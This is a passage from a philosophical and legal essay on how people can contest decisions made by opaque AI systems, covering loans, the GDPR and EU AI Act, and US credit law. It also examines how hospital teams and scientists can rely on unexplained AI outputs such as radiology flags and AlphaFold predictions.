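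*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) gives an everyday example. You believe that John was in London this morning because he was in Holland Park, which is in London. Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at about that time, which undermines your premise that John was in the park. You reply that you saw John there yourself, and Jan's report now rebuts the conclusion you drew from what you saw. Then you learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park and that Jan is his friend. Jan's motive to lie undercuts the inference from his report to the conclusion that John was in Amsterdam. This removes the reason to doubt that John was in London, though it isn't evidence that he was there.

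The applicant could rebut the bank's conclusion by showing that she repaid three similar loans on time. She can do this without knowing anything about the model, but a rebuttal fails if the argument it attacks is stronger. Suppose that four in five of the people the model refuses would default. Just to make repayment as likely as default, she needs evidence that is four times as common among the refused people who would repay as among those who would default. The bank may also reply that the model's output already reflects those three loans, and she cannot check whether it does.

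She might undermine the first premise by showing that the debts on file belong to someone with a similar name, so the model never assessed her. Any applicant could question the second premise, because the bank doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Its evidence that the model is "usually right" may therefore come mostly from people it accepted.

A loan applicant who has just moved from abroad could make an undercutting attack by pointing out that the developers tested the model only on people with long credit histories in the country. Prakken points out that undercutting attacks succeed regardless of which argument is stronger, because they state an exception to the rule that the other side is using. This helps an applicant with little evidence of her own, since she doesn't have to prove that she would repay.

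If a loan officer had refused her because she changed jobs three times in two years, she could also have challenged that reason. She might have explained that her contracts were for fixed terms and ended as planned. If an opaque model refuses her for the same reason, she may never learn that this explanation matters.

| Attack | What the applicant might argue | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
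| Rebut the conclusion | I repaid three similar loans | Her own history, and whether the model has counted it |
| Undermine the first premise | Those debts are not mine | The data the bank used |
| Undermine the second premise | Nobody knows how often the refusals are right | How the developers tested the model |
| Undercut the inference | The tests left out people like me | Whom the tests covered |
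| Attack a particular ground | I changed jobs because my contracts ended | The grounds of the decision |

Only the last of these challenges strictly requires knowing the basis for the model's conclusion. But most of the others require information that the bank or its supplier has and the applicant doesn't.

### A graph of three arguments

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out which arguments survive a dispute. His method ignores what the arguments are about and considers only which ones defeat which. In Prakken's version, each argument gets the label "in" or "out" by two rules:

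- An argument is in if and only if every argument that defeats it is out.
- An argument is out if and only if some argument that defeats it is in.

Suppose the applicant and the bank have these arguments:

- **A:** The model refuses this applicant and is usually right, so the bank should refuse her.
- **B:** This case is unlike those on which the developers tested the model.
- **C:** The validation records show that the developers did test such cases, with the usual results.

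B undercuts A, and C defeats B by denying what it claims:

C → B → A

Nothing defeats C, so it is in. B is therefore out, and since B was the only argument against A, A is in. Prakken describes C as *reinstating* A. If nobody can produce C, nothing defeats B, so B is in and A is out. The model's output and the applicant's circumstances are the same in both disputes, which differ only in whether someone can produce the records.

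The records can also give the applicant an argument. Suppose they show that the developers tested an earlier version of the model. Call this argument D. It defeats C, so B is in again and A falls:

D → C → B → A

If the bank asserts that the tests covered such cases but shows no records, B and C may be equally strong and defeat each other. The rules then allow one labelling in which B is in and another in which C is in. A is therefore only *defensible* in Prakken's terms, rather than *justified* or *overruled*, and this seems a poor basis for refusing someone a mortgage.

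The graph doesn't show who has to produce the records. If the applicant has to support B before the bank has to answer it, she will usually fail, because she can't see whom the tests covered, and A will stand unopposed. If she only has to raise B, the bank must produce C or lose. According to Huang and Grote, the institution's burden of proof covers only the model's overall reliability, and the decision subject has to detect the error in her own case. It would be fair for the applicant to say what is unusual about her, which she knows, and for the bank to show that the tests covered people with that trait.

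### Contesting a decision as a dialogue

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for contesting a decision through dialogue. A person may contest the input, the algorithm or the output, and she and a representative of the institution take turns giving arguments. If a bank refused her a loan, she might argue that the decision is unfair, that the bank misapplied its own rule, or that it lent to someone with the same characteristics. The dialogue ends when one side cannot answer.

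In one example, a bank tells an applicant that he cannot have a youth loan because he is over 18. He replies that he can, because he is unemployed and under 25. His argument is stronger if the loan's conditions include that exception. The bank answers that his identity card gives his age as 26, and he loses unless he can show that the card is wrong or that the bank misread it.

A party may also begin with a bare claim, such as "your loan should be rejected". The other party can dispute it by claiming the opposite, which amounts to asking "why?" and obliges the first party to give a reason. This helps protect someone who has no evidence yet.

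Dignum and colleagues assume that nobody can see inside the algorithm. The institution's representative therefore has to show that the decision complies with the institution's policy and the law, but doesn't have to show how the model reached it. They point out that an applicant's age may explain a loan refusal without justifying it. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to cite an acceptable rule, for example that borrowers must finish repaying before they retire.

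This works well for decisions that follow stated rules. But a bank that refuses people because a model predicts default may have no rule except "refuse anyone the model scores above 0.7", and the dialogue soon returns to the model's record. The representative may also find a respectable policy that fits the refusal even though the model responded to something else, just as the caseworker gave Oliver a reason that was not the real one. An applicant could win or lose such a dialogue without learning what counted against her.

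### Why people might be owed an explanation

Kate Vredenburgh's 2022 defence of a right to explanation rests on *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to look after her own interests when institutions make decisions about her. Huang and Grote report that Vredenburgh regards the ability to contest decisions as central to it. One of her examples is Kyle Behm, whose applications for low-skilled service jobs failed because of his personality test results. Behm had bipolar disorder, and a lawsuit alleged that the tests screened out people with certain mental health conditions and had no bearing on the work. Bringing that lawsuit required knowing that the test results counted.

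Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, is more concerned with decisions people have yet to face. He imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects all candidates for government jobs from a questionnaire. No other system or team of people would choose better. Applicants trust GOV-1, can ask for a separate assessment, and can hold the government to account for mistakes. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to aim for high grades, go abroad on an exchange or stay in the student union, or how much else in her life to give up for it. Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine people's *autonomy*, their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals, even when the system is accurate and fair. He adds that people are less responsible for an outcome if they had no idea how to bring it about.

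This is a strong argument because better testing would not answer it. It also avoids a double standard, since a human committee that hid its criteria would do the same harm. But telling people what GOV-1 rewards might make it less accurate. If exchange programmes predict good officials only because curious people choose them, the prediction will weaken once everyone enrols to raise their scores. Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people can adapt in this way more easily, so disclosure could increase inequality.

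Seth Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for automated systems that determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. According to Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Lazar holds that those who design and use such systems owe the public an explanation good enough for a reasonable person to determine that the power over her is legitimate. A correct refusal can fail this test, just as a correct verdict from a secret court would.

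### Whether information about the whole system is enough

All three arguments support some kind of explanation, but not necessarily one for each decision. Abiri agrees that opacity damages legitimacy but thinks institutions can offer substitutes where they cannot explain individual outputs. They can publish stable principles about what a system is for and what it will not do, send people short letters giving reasons when the stakes are high, and let them ask for a second look. Other critics of a right to explanation go further. Huang and Grote describe a 2025 proposal by Grote and Norbert Paulo for independent institutions to establish that models are safe, much as they do for medicines. Grote and Paulo doubted that laypeople could understand algorithmic explanations well enough to use them.

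Information about the whole system could answer much of Vaassen's worry, because he asks only for the patterns that hold robustly across applicants. Future applicants need to know if a degree is essential for almost everyone, but nobody needs to know if a Twitter handle without numerals helps one narrow group by 0.02 percent. A government could publish the robust patterns without explaining any particular decision. Publishing information about the system could also partly meet Lazar's demand, because a reasonable person judging an institution's power would want to know its rules and who made them.

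A general description of an AI system is less adequate for contesting a decision. Dyrkolbotn and Pedersen (2018), in *The legally mandated approximate language about AI*, explain that if a system follows written rules, a person can apply the rules to her own data and work out why it decided as it did. Suppose a bank publishes that it refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income. An applicant who pays 35 percent and is refused knows that something has gone wrong. A neural network has no such short list of rules, so a general description does not let her check what it did with her data.

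Abiri's letters would help if they gave the real reasons for a refusal. But a bank that doesn't know why its model refused someone can't give them, and may be tempted to write plausible ones instead. A second look can correct the outcome if the reviewer assesses the application afresh, but a reviewer who mainly checks that the model is reliable will probably confirm the refusal. In either case, the applicant won't learn from the review what to change next time.

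### What counterfactual explanations let a person contest

A counterfactual explanation might tell an applicant, "had your income been $5,000 higher, you would have been accepted." The usual way to produce one is to search for the version of the application closest to the original that gets a different decision. The search takes little computation and can work on any model, because it needs only inputs and outputs. Most people can understand the resulting explanation.

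Such a statement can be useful for *recourse*, which means finding out how to get a better decision in future, but it can mislead because features affect one another. An applicant who earns $5,000 more will probably also save more, so she might need a smaller rise than the statement suggests. If she has to move to an expensive city to earn the extra money, $5,000 might not be enough.

Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactual explanations also provide *contestability*, which they define as giving a person information she can use to demand that an institution revoke its decision about her. They count review and correction as forms of revocation. The information need only show a serious possibility that the decision was wrong, not prove it. That seems the right standard, because people who had to prove an error to get a review would seldom get one. To keep the question simple, they assume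 that no human makes the final decision.

In a discrimination case, a counterfactual such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own for the applicant to demand a review. Behm, however, has to show that he would have got an interview with a better test result, that his disorder lowered the result, and that the disorder would not have affected his work. He had earlier job reports to support the last point, but another applicant with the same result might not.

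Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, which Huang and Grote call the "Rashomon problem". In their example, Kenji, a rejected job applicant, would have been hired if he had another year's experience, and also if he had been white. An employer who reports only the smallest change might mention the experience, and Kenji would then go and gain it when he had grounds to object. People mostly can't change the features that matter for discrimination, such as race and age, so explanations chosen to help applicants improve their applications will tend to omit those features. An employer could also deliberately choose the least embarrassing of the true explanations.

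A complete set of counterfactuals would be large. A model might reject a Black woman even if she were white, and even if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing each feature separately would miss this discrimination. With *n* forbidden features and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

If changing a person's race leaves the model's output the same, the model may still discriminate. When race is not among the inputs, changing it can't alter the output, but the model may still use postcodes, which in a segregated city reveal a good deal about race.

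Counterfactuals can also supply an undercutting attack. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he ate meat. This makes sense for most vegans, whose diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose sufferers tend to have too much iron. He can accept that the model is 95 percent accurate and still give a good reason to think that his case is among the 5 percent it gets wrong. To do so, he has to know that the model took his diet into account, and he needs enough medical knowledge to recognise why it shouldn't count against him.

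Counterfactuals are a roundabout way to find errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records list her debt payments as 50 percent of her income, when they are really 35 percent. She will spot the mistake if the bank tells her she would have been accepted with payments below 40 percent, but not if it tells her she would have been accepted with a larger deposit, which may be equally true. As Huang and Grote observe, the bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

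They propose that people should be able to ask a model their own "what if" questions. Behm could ask about his personality test and then about his race, instead of receiving an answer that someone else chose. The number of questions would have to be limited, since enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People would also need help deciding what to ask, so Huang and Grote adopt Vredenburgh's suggestion of *case workers*, who would know the law, the statistics and earlier disputes.

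This is a considerable improvement, but it is expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. Institutions would be sensible to start with the cheaper measures, such as letting everyone see and correct their own data and letting anyone with an unusual case ask whether the tests covered it. They could then reserve case workers for decisions that seriously affect people's lives.

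### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The right covers decisions that an organisation makes with the person's explicit consent or because a contract requires them. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the decision about that person or only a general description of the system. Dyrkolbotn and Pedersen argued in 2018 that the purpose of the information was to give the person a basis for contesting the decision, so telling someone that an "industry standard" algorithm had rated them a high risk would not be enough.

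The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, so the difficulties that Huang and Grote describe are now legally relevant.

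A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The rules cover only "solely" automated decisions, but in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules just by having an employee approve decisions that follow the score.

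The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. Vaassen complained in 2022 that the draft Act required transparency towards the organisations using AI but hardly any towards the people affected. Article 86 of the final Act partly addresses this complaint. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. If a decision based on such a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that made it for an explanation. The organisation must tell her what role the system played and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to explain how the model works.

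Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so its original date arguably still holds. But the right it grants exists only for high-risk systems, and an applicant would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

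In the United States, a lender must explain a refusal of credit whether or not it uses AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the rule's official commentary, the lender must give the actual reasons, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to her. A lender that can't identify what counted against an applicant therefore can't comply, however accurate its model is.

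Under the commentary, the lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived there too briefly. In Toulmin's terms, she gets data without a warrant. She can check whether the lender has her address history right. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets her get a free copy and dispute errors in it. But she can't learn from the notice how much longer she would have to stay, or whether the lender's reasoning makes sense for someone who moved to care for a parent.

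In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove the *effects test* from its Regulation B. Under this test, a lending practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend it to. Under the proposal, lenders would still have to give reasons, so an applicant could still learn that her postcode had counted against her, but she could no longer use Regulation B to challenge the practice on the basis of its effects alone.

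## How expert teams can use a conclusion that comes without reasons

A loan applicant who contests a refusal argues with the bank from outside, but experts within an institution often decide together and accept most of what their colleagues tell them. At a hospital case conference, where specialists meet to agree on a patient's treatment, the surgeon takes the pathologist's word about the tissue, and the pathologist takes the surgeon's word about the operation. An opaque AI system may therefore seem able to join the team as one more source whose results the others accept without checking.

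### Results that no one person can check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reported measurements of short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Groups in five places went through more than two million photographs and isolated 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

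Hardwig's defence of deference to experts also covers the members of such a team, who can rationally believe the result because they know their colleagues are competent and have done the necessary work. Hardwig leaves open who *knows* the result. Each member may know it "vicariously", without having most of the evidence, or the team may know it although no single member does. In both cases, somebody understands each piece of evidence and could explain it to another specialist. Neither answer was meant to cover a team in which software supplies one of the pieces and nobody knows the grounds for it.

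### Whether a team needs someone to trust

Philosophers who have developed Hardwig's idea mostly hold that science depends on trust as well as on reliance. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, accepts this and argues that it leaves the use of opaque AI unexplained. Her argument has three premises:

- *Trust is necessary*: When scientists depend on work they cannot check, they have to be able to trust somebody who is accountable for it.
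- *The system is not accountable*: An opaque AI system cannot take responsibility for anything, so scientists can rely on it but not trust it.
- *Nobody else can answer for it*: No person can take full responsibility for what the system produces, because no person fully grasps how it does so.

If all three are true, the usual account of why scientists may depend on one another does not extend to opaque AI. Koskinen draws that conclusion, but she grants that the systems are highly useful and doesn't ask scientists to give them up.

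Trust seems necessary because a colleague may invent data, work carelessly or steal an idea, as well as make honest mistakes, and her past accuracy doesn't rule this out. She also makes choices that depend on values. Someone who sorts thousands of tissue samples has to decide whether to count doubtful ones as cancerous, which means risking either more false alarms or more missed cancers. Her colleagues have to trust that she chose acceptably. Training, peer review and good records keep this trust from being blind, but they only work if the reviewers and record-keepers are trustworthy too.

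Instruments are not accountable, but this usually does no harm. Most biologists couldn't explain every part of an electron microscope, but they can trust the engineers who built it and understand it. Koskinen argues that opaque AI has no engineers who understand it in this way. This argument holds only if the software is opaque to everyone, not just to its users. Boge and Paul Grünke call a process *fundamentally* opaque if no one can know all its relevant elements. This is a stronger condition than Humphreys's essential opacity, and neural networks may meet it only for now.

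Koskinen has a good answer to the objection that people are opaque too. Whoever makes a scientific claim has to support it with reasons that others can examine, and those reasons need not resemble the thinking that led to it. When a claim comes from an opaque AI system, there may be no such reasons to give. Koskinen agrees that opacity is harmless when scientists use the system only to suggest ideas that they then justify independently, as in Duede's cases. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* similarly observes that in mathematics, an answer without steps that people can follow is fragile until somebody very skilled has checked it.

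### Who can answer for an opaque system

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, points out that many AI models used in science, such as decision trees, are transparent, and that they often perform as well as opaque ones. This limits how much of science Koskinen's argument covers but does not challenge its premises. It is also of little help with scans, because the claim he quotes from Rudin about equal performance concerns data with naturally meaningful features, such as a person's age, and the brightness of one point in an image is not such a feature.

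His main reply is to the claim that nobody else can answer for an opaque system. He argues that a person who takes responsibility for a system needs to be able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures, but doesn't need to understand everything that goes on inside it. Parents have to answer for the damage their three-year-old does, although they may not fully understand why he did it. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, they couldn't take responsibility even for their own work. Peters adds that Koskinen's standard would let AI companies disown any output they couldn't explain.

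The example of the child is weak because parents who pay for a broken window don't vouch for their son's account of how it broke, while a team needs somebody to vouch for the software's conclusions. In a response that Peters quotes, Koskinen similarly wrote that developers may be morally and even legally responsible for a tool, although they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility" for it. The point about researchers is better, because scientists deal with the opacity of their own minds by using methods that catch their errors, and developers can use such methods on a network.

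Koskinen responded that a scientist can also publish everything that others need to evaluate her result. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that developers can do something comparable. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She supports her diagnosis by highlighting protein plaques in one region and by citing her training on thousands of scans and her high accuracy. Similarly, a post-hoc explanation method can highlight the features that most affected a network's output, and developers can report the network's training and accuracy. They can also cover the highlighted features to see whether the output changes, or check whether several methods highlight the same features. If this works, people can answer for an output by giving public reasons for it, so Peters's reply also targets Koskinen's last premise.

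The comparison holds for training and accuracy but only partly for the highlighted features. Plaques are a reason for the diagnosis because doctors already know they accompany Alzheimer's. A highlighted patch in which doctors see nothing unusual gives them no such reason. In the biopsy case, developers can therefore vouch for the software's record but not for this particular flag.

Peters also suggests that trust comes in degrees. A team could then trust research based on opaque AI somewhat less than other research, instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. This seems sensible, since teams already give more weight to a finding that several members can see for themselves.

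### AlphaFold2

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, denies that this kind of trust is necessary and offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. AlphaFold2 is a neural network from DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein's chain of amino acids folds. Biologists rely on it although nobody knows everything it learned in training. According to Ortmann, the case for relying on such a system depends on whether trustworthy researchers have compellingly established, empirically, that it is reliable for the purpose at hand.

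This reply changes Koskinen's premise about trust more than it refutes it. Scientists still have to trust accountable people, because evaluators can be careless or dishonest. But those people answer for the testing, which they can fully understand, and not for how each output came about. This seems the most useful of the replies to Koskinen for a hospital, because it identifies someone the radiologist and her colleagues could reasonably ask to account for the software.

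AlphaFold2 suits this kind of evaluation because laboratories can determine a protein's structure independently. In CASP, a regular contest, organisers give teams the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so developers cannot have trained their models on the answers. AlphaFold2 clearly won in 2020. It also gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, where above 90 counts as very high. Many parts of animal and plant proteins score lower, and biologists can use the scores to get some idea of which parts to doubt.

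The evidence is less direct for most of what AlphaFold has produced. Laboratories had determined about 170,000 protein structures by 2020, whereas AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million by 2024. Daria Zakharova writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that most scientists who use the predicted structures assume they are right. Drug researchers, for example, test the molecules they select but not the predicted structures they started from. Zakharova argues that standard validation cannot establish AlphaFold's reliability on proteins whose structure nobody knows. The paper also argues that a good record does not turn a prediction into scientific knowledge. People would not treat a "science guru's" predictions as knowledge, even if the guru had often predicted which discoveries would deserve a Nobel Prize.

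Zakharova nevertheless thinks that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and concludes that such knowledge can rest on principles no human has access to. This goes well beyond Hardwig's case, in which the team members had all the evidence between them.

Zakharova seems too pessimistic about testing. Whenever a laboratory determines a new structure, biologists can compare it with an earlier prediction, so they keep learning how AlphaFold performs on structures that were unknown when it predicted them. Song (2026) likewise argues that AlphaFold's reliability depends on how its predictions fit in with other scientific products and communities. But biologists can make these comparisons only for proteins whose structures laboratories can determine, so they may be slow to notice if AlphaFold does worse on the others.

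A case conference is in a weaker position than these biologists because it has far fewer past cases to learn from. A patient also suffers if the conference relies on a wrong output, whereas a wrong structure often wastes only laboratory time.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even if the conference has good evidence that its software is reliable and trusts the people who tested it, it still has to combine the software's conclusion with its members' opinions. That is hard without knowing what each opinion is based on.

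Take a region that has a one-in-ten chance of being cancerous before anyone examines the scan, which means odds of 1 to 9. This time the radiologist finds the region suspicious, and the software flags it too. Each finding is six times as likely for a cancerous region as for a harmless one, so each multiplies the odds by 6. If the findings are independent, the odds become:

1/9 × 6 × 6 = 36/9

That is 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. But if the radiologist and the software both responded to the same irregular edge, there is only one finding, and the odds are:

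1/9 × 6 = 6/9

The probability is then 40 percent. A team that would operate at 80 percent might well order another test at 40.

The radiologist and the software can have exactly the same error rates in both situations. Suppose that each marks 60 percent of cancerous regions and 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 regions, 100 of which are cancerous, they would both mark these:

| What they respond to | Cancerous regions | Harmless regions | Share cancerous |
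|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| The same feature | 60 | 90 | 40% |

If the second opinion came from a colleague, the radiologist could ask what the colleague had noticed. If both had relied on the edge, they would know that their agreement rested on a single finding. With opaque software, the hospital can look up how often the regions that both marked turned out to be cancerous. On average, this rate is a good substitute for reasons, but it does not distinguish individual cases. If the radiologist and the software use the same feature in half of the regions and unrelated features in the other half, about 49 percent of the regions that both mark will be cancerous. That figure is much too low for some patients and somewhat too high for others, and the team cannot tell which group a patient belongs to.

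Hardwig similarly argues that appeals to authority add no evidence. When a layperson learns that an expert has evidence for a claim, the case for the claim is no stronger than before, because the expert's evidence already counted. He concludes that the layperson has good reasons for her belief but no evidence for it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this conclusion and thinks one can do so while still accepting that experts depend on each other. Whoever is right, the conference should not count the surgeon's agreement as a further finding if he agrees only because the radiologist told him what she saw. A radiologist who sees the flag before she reads the scan may also be partly repeating it, so she should write down her own opinion before she sees the flag.

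### Voting on premises or on conclusions

A team also needs its members' reasons when it votes. Suppose that a surgeon, an oncologist and a radiologist have to decide whether to remove a growth. They agree to operate only if the growth is cancerous and the patient could withstand the operation. Their opinions are as follows:

| | Is the growth cancerous? | Could the patient withstand surgery? | Operate? |
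|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oncologist | Yes | No | No |
| Radiologist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the team accepts each of the two premises, which together imply that the team should operate, yet a majority opposes operating. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. The team will operate if it votes on the premises but not if it votes on the conclusion, even though no member has reasoned badly.

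Now suppose that software replaces the radiologist and reports only "do not operate". The surgeon and the oncologist both think the growth is cancerous, so that premise has a majority whatever the software's assessment. They disagree about whether the patient could withstand surgery, so the software has the deciding vote on that premise. Its output could mean that the growth is harmless, that the patient is too frail, or both. A vote on the premises favours operating only if the output means just that the growth is harmless. Since nobody can find out what the output means, the team can vote only on the conclusion.

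This matters because a vote on the conclusion isn't always better. Suppose each member is right about each premise 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the patient should have the operation, a vote on the premises will approve it about 80 percent of the time, and a vote on the conclusion about 70 percent. If the growth is cancerous but the patient is too frail, a vote on the premises will wrongly approve the operation about 9 percent of the time, and a vote on the conclusion about 7 percent. A team more worried about leaving a cancer untreated than about operating on a frail patient may therefore prefer to vote on the premises.

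Most teams talk before they vote. The oncologist might explain that she is worried about the patient's heart, and then change her mind when the surgeon mentions a recent test that showed it was sound. The test should also count against the software's output if that output reflected the same concern, but nobody knows whether it did.

As in Alice's case, separate predictions would help the team more than a recommendation. Members could compare the software's estimates of the chance of cancer and of surviving the operation with their own opinions on each, and set aside one estimate while still using the other.

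### When an expert and a system disagree

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. In an example from David Christensen, two friends work out in their heads each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They are equally good at arithmetic, so it seems that both should become less confident until they have checked. But if one of them gets $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can dismiss that answer.

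A radiologist and a system with equally good records on a certain kind of scan are like these friends in that neither is more likely to be right. The friends, however, can go through their sums together. Hardwig says that a layperson may object to what an expert says, but the expert has to judge whether the objection is any good, whereas equals can judge each other's objections. With an opaque system, nobody can properly judge the radiologist's objection, because she cannot find out whether the software has already allowed for it, as with the old scar.

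The software and the radiologist may also have different evidence. The software may respond to differences in brightness too faint for human eyes, while the radiologist may have examined the patient. In that case they are not peers in the strict sense, and the team has to consider what each one's evidence adds.

A second radiologist can settle some of these disagreements. Suppose that the first radiologist and the software each read about 90 percent of such scans correctly and make their errors independently. When they disagree, either is equally likely to be right. If another equally accurate and independent radiologist agrees with the first, the odds are 9 to 1 that the radiologists are right. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things. If the only sign of cancer is one that people cannot see, the second radiologist will see nothing whether or not the region is cancerous,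 so her agreement leaves the odds even.

A second radiologist is therefore most useful when the dispute is about something visible, such as whether an edge is irregular. To find out whether the software has detected something people cannot see, the team needs a source that makes different kinds of errors. This could be another kind of scan, a program that other developers trained on other data, or a biopsy.

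Experts can often use a system's conclusion without giving up their own. In the earlier biopsy case, the hospital's records showed a one-in-ten chance of cancer when the software flagged a region and the radiologists saw nothing. The radiologist can accept that figure while still seeing nothing on the scan, and the team can offer a biopsy based on it. If the treatment would be hard to undo, such as removing a breast, an unresolved disagreement is a reason to get more evidence first.

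When there is no time for that, someone who can be held accountable should make the decision. If the system has the better record on such cases, and she knows nothing relevant that it might have missed, she should follow its conclusion even if she disagrees, or be able to explain why she didn't. Lim and colleagues fear that she may not learn from the disagreement what she overlooked. But if the hospital records whether the doctor or the system was right, it will have more evidence about which to trust the next time they disagree.

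### How radiologists in three departments used opaque results

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how radiologists respond when an AI tool's result differs from their own judgement. They did their fieldwork in a major American hospital where three departments used AI tools, one to diagnose breast cancer, one to diagnose lung cancer and one to determine bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' initial judgements and came without reasons, which made the radiologists more uncertain.

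Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer consistently took the AI tool's results into account in their final judgements. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call *AI interrogation practices*, which are ways of relating a tool's results to one's own judgement and reconciling the two when they conflict. The radiologists in the other departments either regularly ignored the tool's results or accepted them without much reflection.

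A hospital that ignores a tool's result or accepts it unthinkingly ends up with one opinion where it meant to have two. Interrogating the result keeps both opinions and doesn't require anyone to explain the network. A radiologist could begin by asking what she must have missed if the tool is right, and then look for it, as in the biopsy case, where the flag led to the irregular edge.

This takes time, and Lebovitz and colleagues stress that the radiologists were already overextended, so a hospital that wants its staff to work this way has to give them that time. The study doesn't establish how much patients would gain, because the researchers observed how radiologists used the tools' results but didn't test whether their diagnoses were more accurate. The three departments also had different tasks and tools, so the radiologists' habits may not fully explain why only one department used its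 tool well.

### Giving people and software separate tasks

Some more recent proposals would leave radiologists with fewer results to interrogate. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports on an editorial in which the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar call for a clear separation between the roles of AI systems and radiologists. Rajpurkar describes the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence", which fits the two departments that failed to engage with their tools. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, also favours clearly defined roles over merging human and AI decisions without structure.

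According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, there are three ways to separate the roles:

- *AI first*: The system does preparatory work, such as collecting the patient's history from her records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- *Doctor first*: The radiologist interprets the scan, and the system then drafts the report or recommends follow-up procedures.
- *Case allocation*: The system may handle routine cases alone, while radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones.

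When only the radiologist interprets the scan, the team has no second opinion to count twice, but the software also can't catch a cancer she misses. Letting the system go first adds a further risk, because its summary of the patient's history could omit an old operation and mislead her without her knowing.

Allocating cases would save the most time, but no doctor would have looked at the routine scans, so no one could give those patients reasons based on what the scans show. If the same opaque system also decides which cases are routine, whatever makes it misread a difficult scan may also make it classify the scan as routine, and no radiologist would see it. A hospital could look for such mistakes by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans classified as routine without seeing the system's output.

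## What happens when experts rely on opaque systems, and which uses keep decisions explainable

If software reads routine scans alone, the decisions are as accurate as the software. Most institutions put a person between the software and the decision, partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. The accuracy of the decisions then depends on how that person uses the output. Buijsman argues that London, Krishnan and other defenders of opaque systems overlook this. He grants for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but replies that an accurate system can still lead to poor ones. His argument is about what institutions are justified in doing, so computational reliabilism could still be right about what people are justified in believing.

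### How accuracy gets lost on the way to a decision

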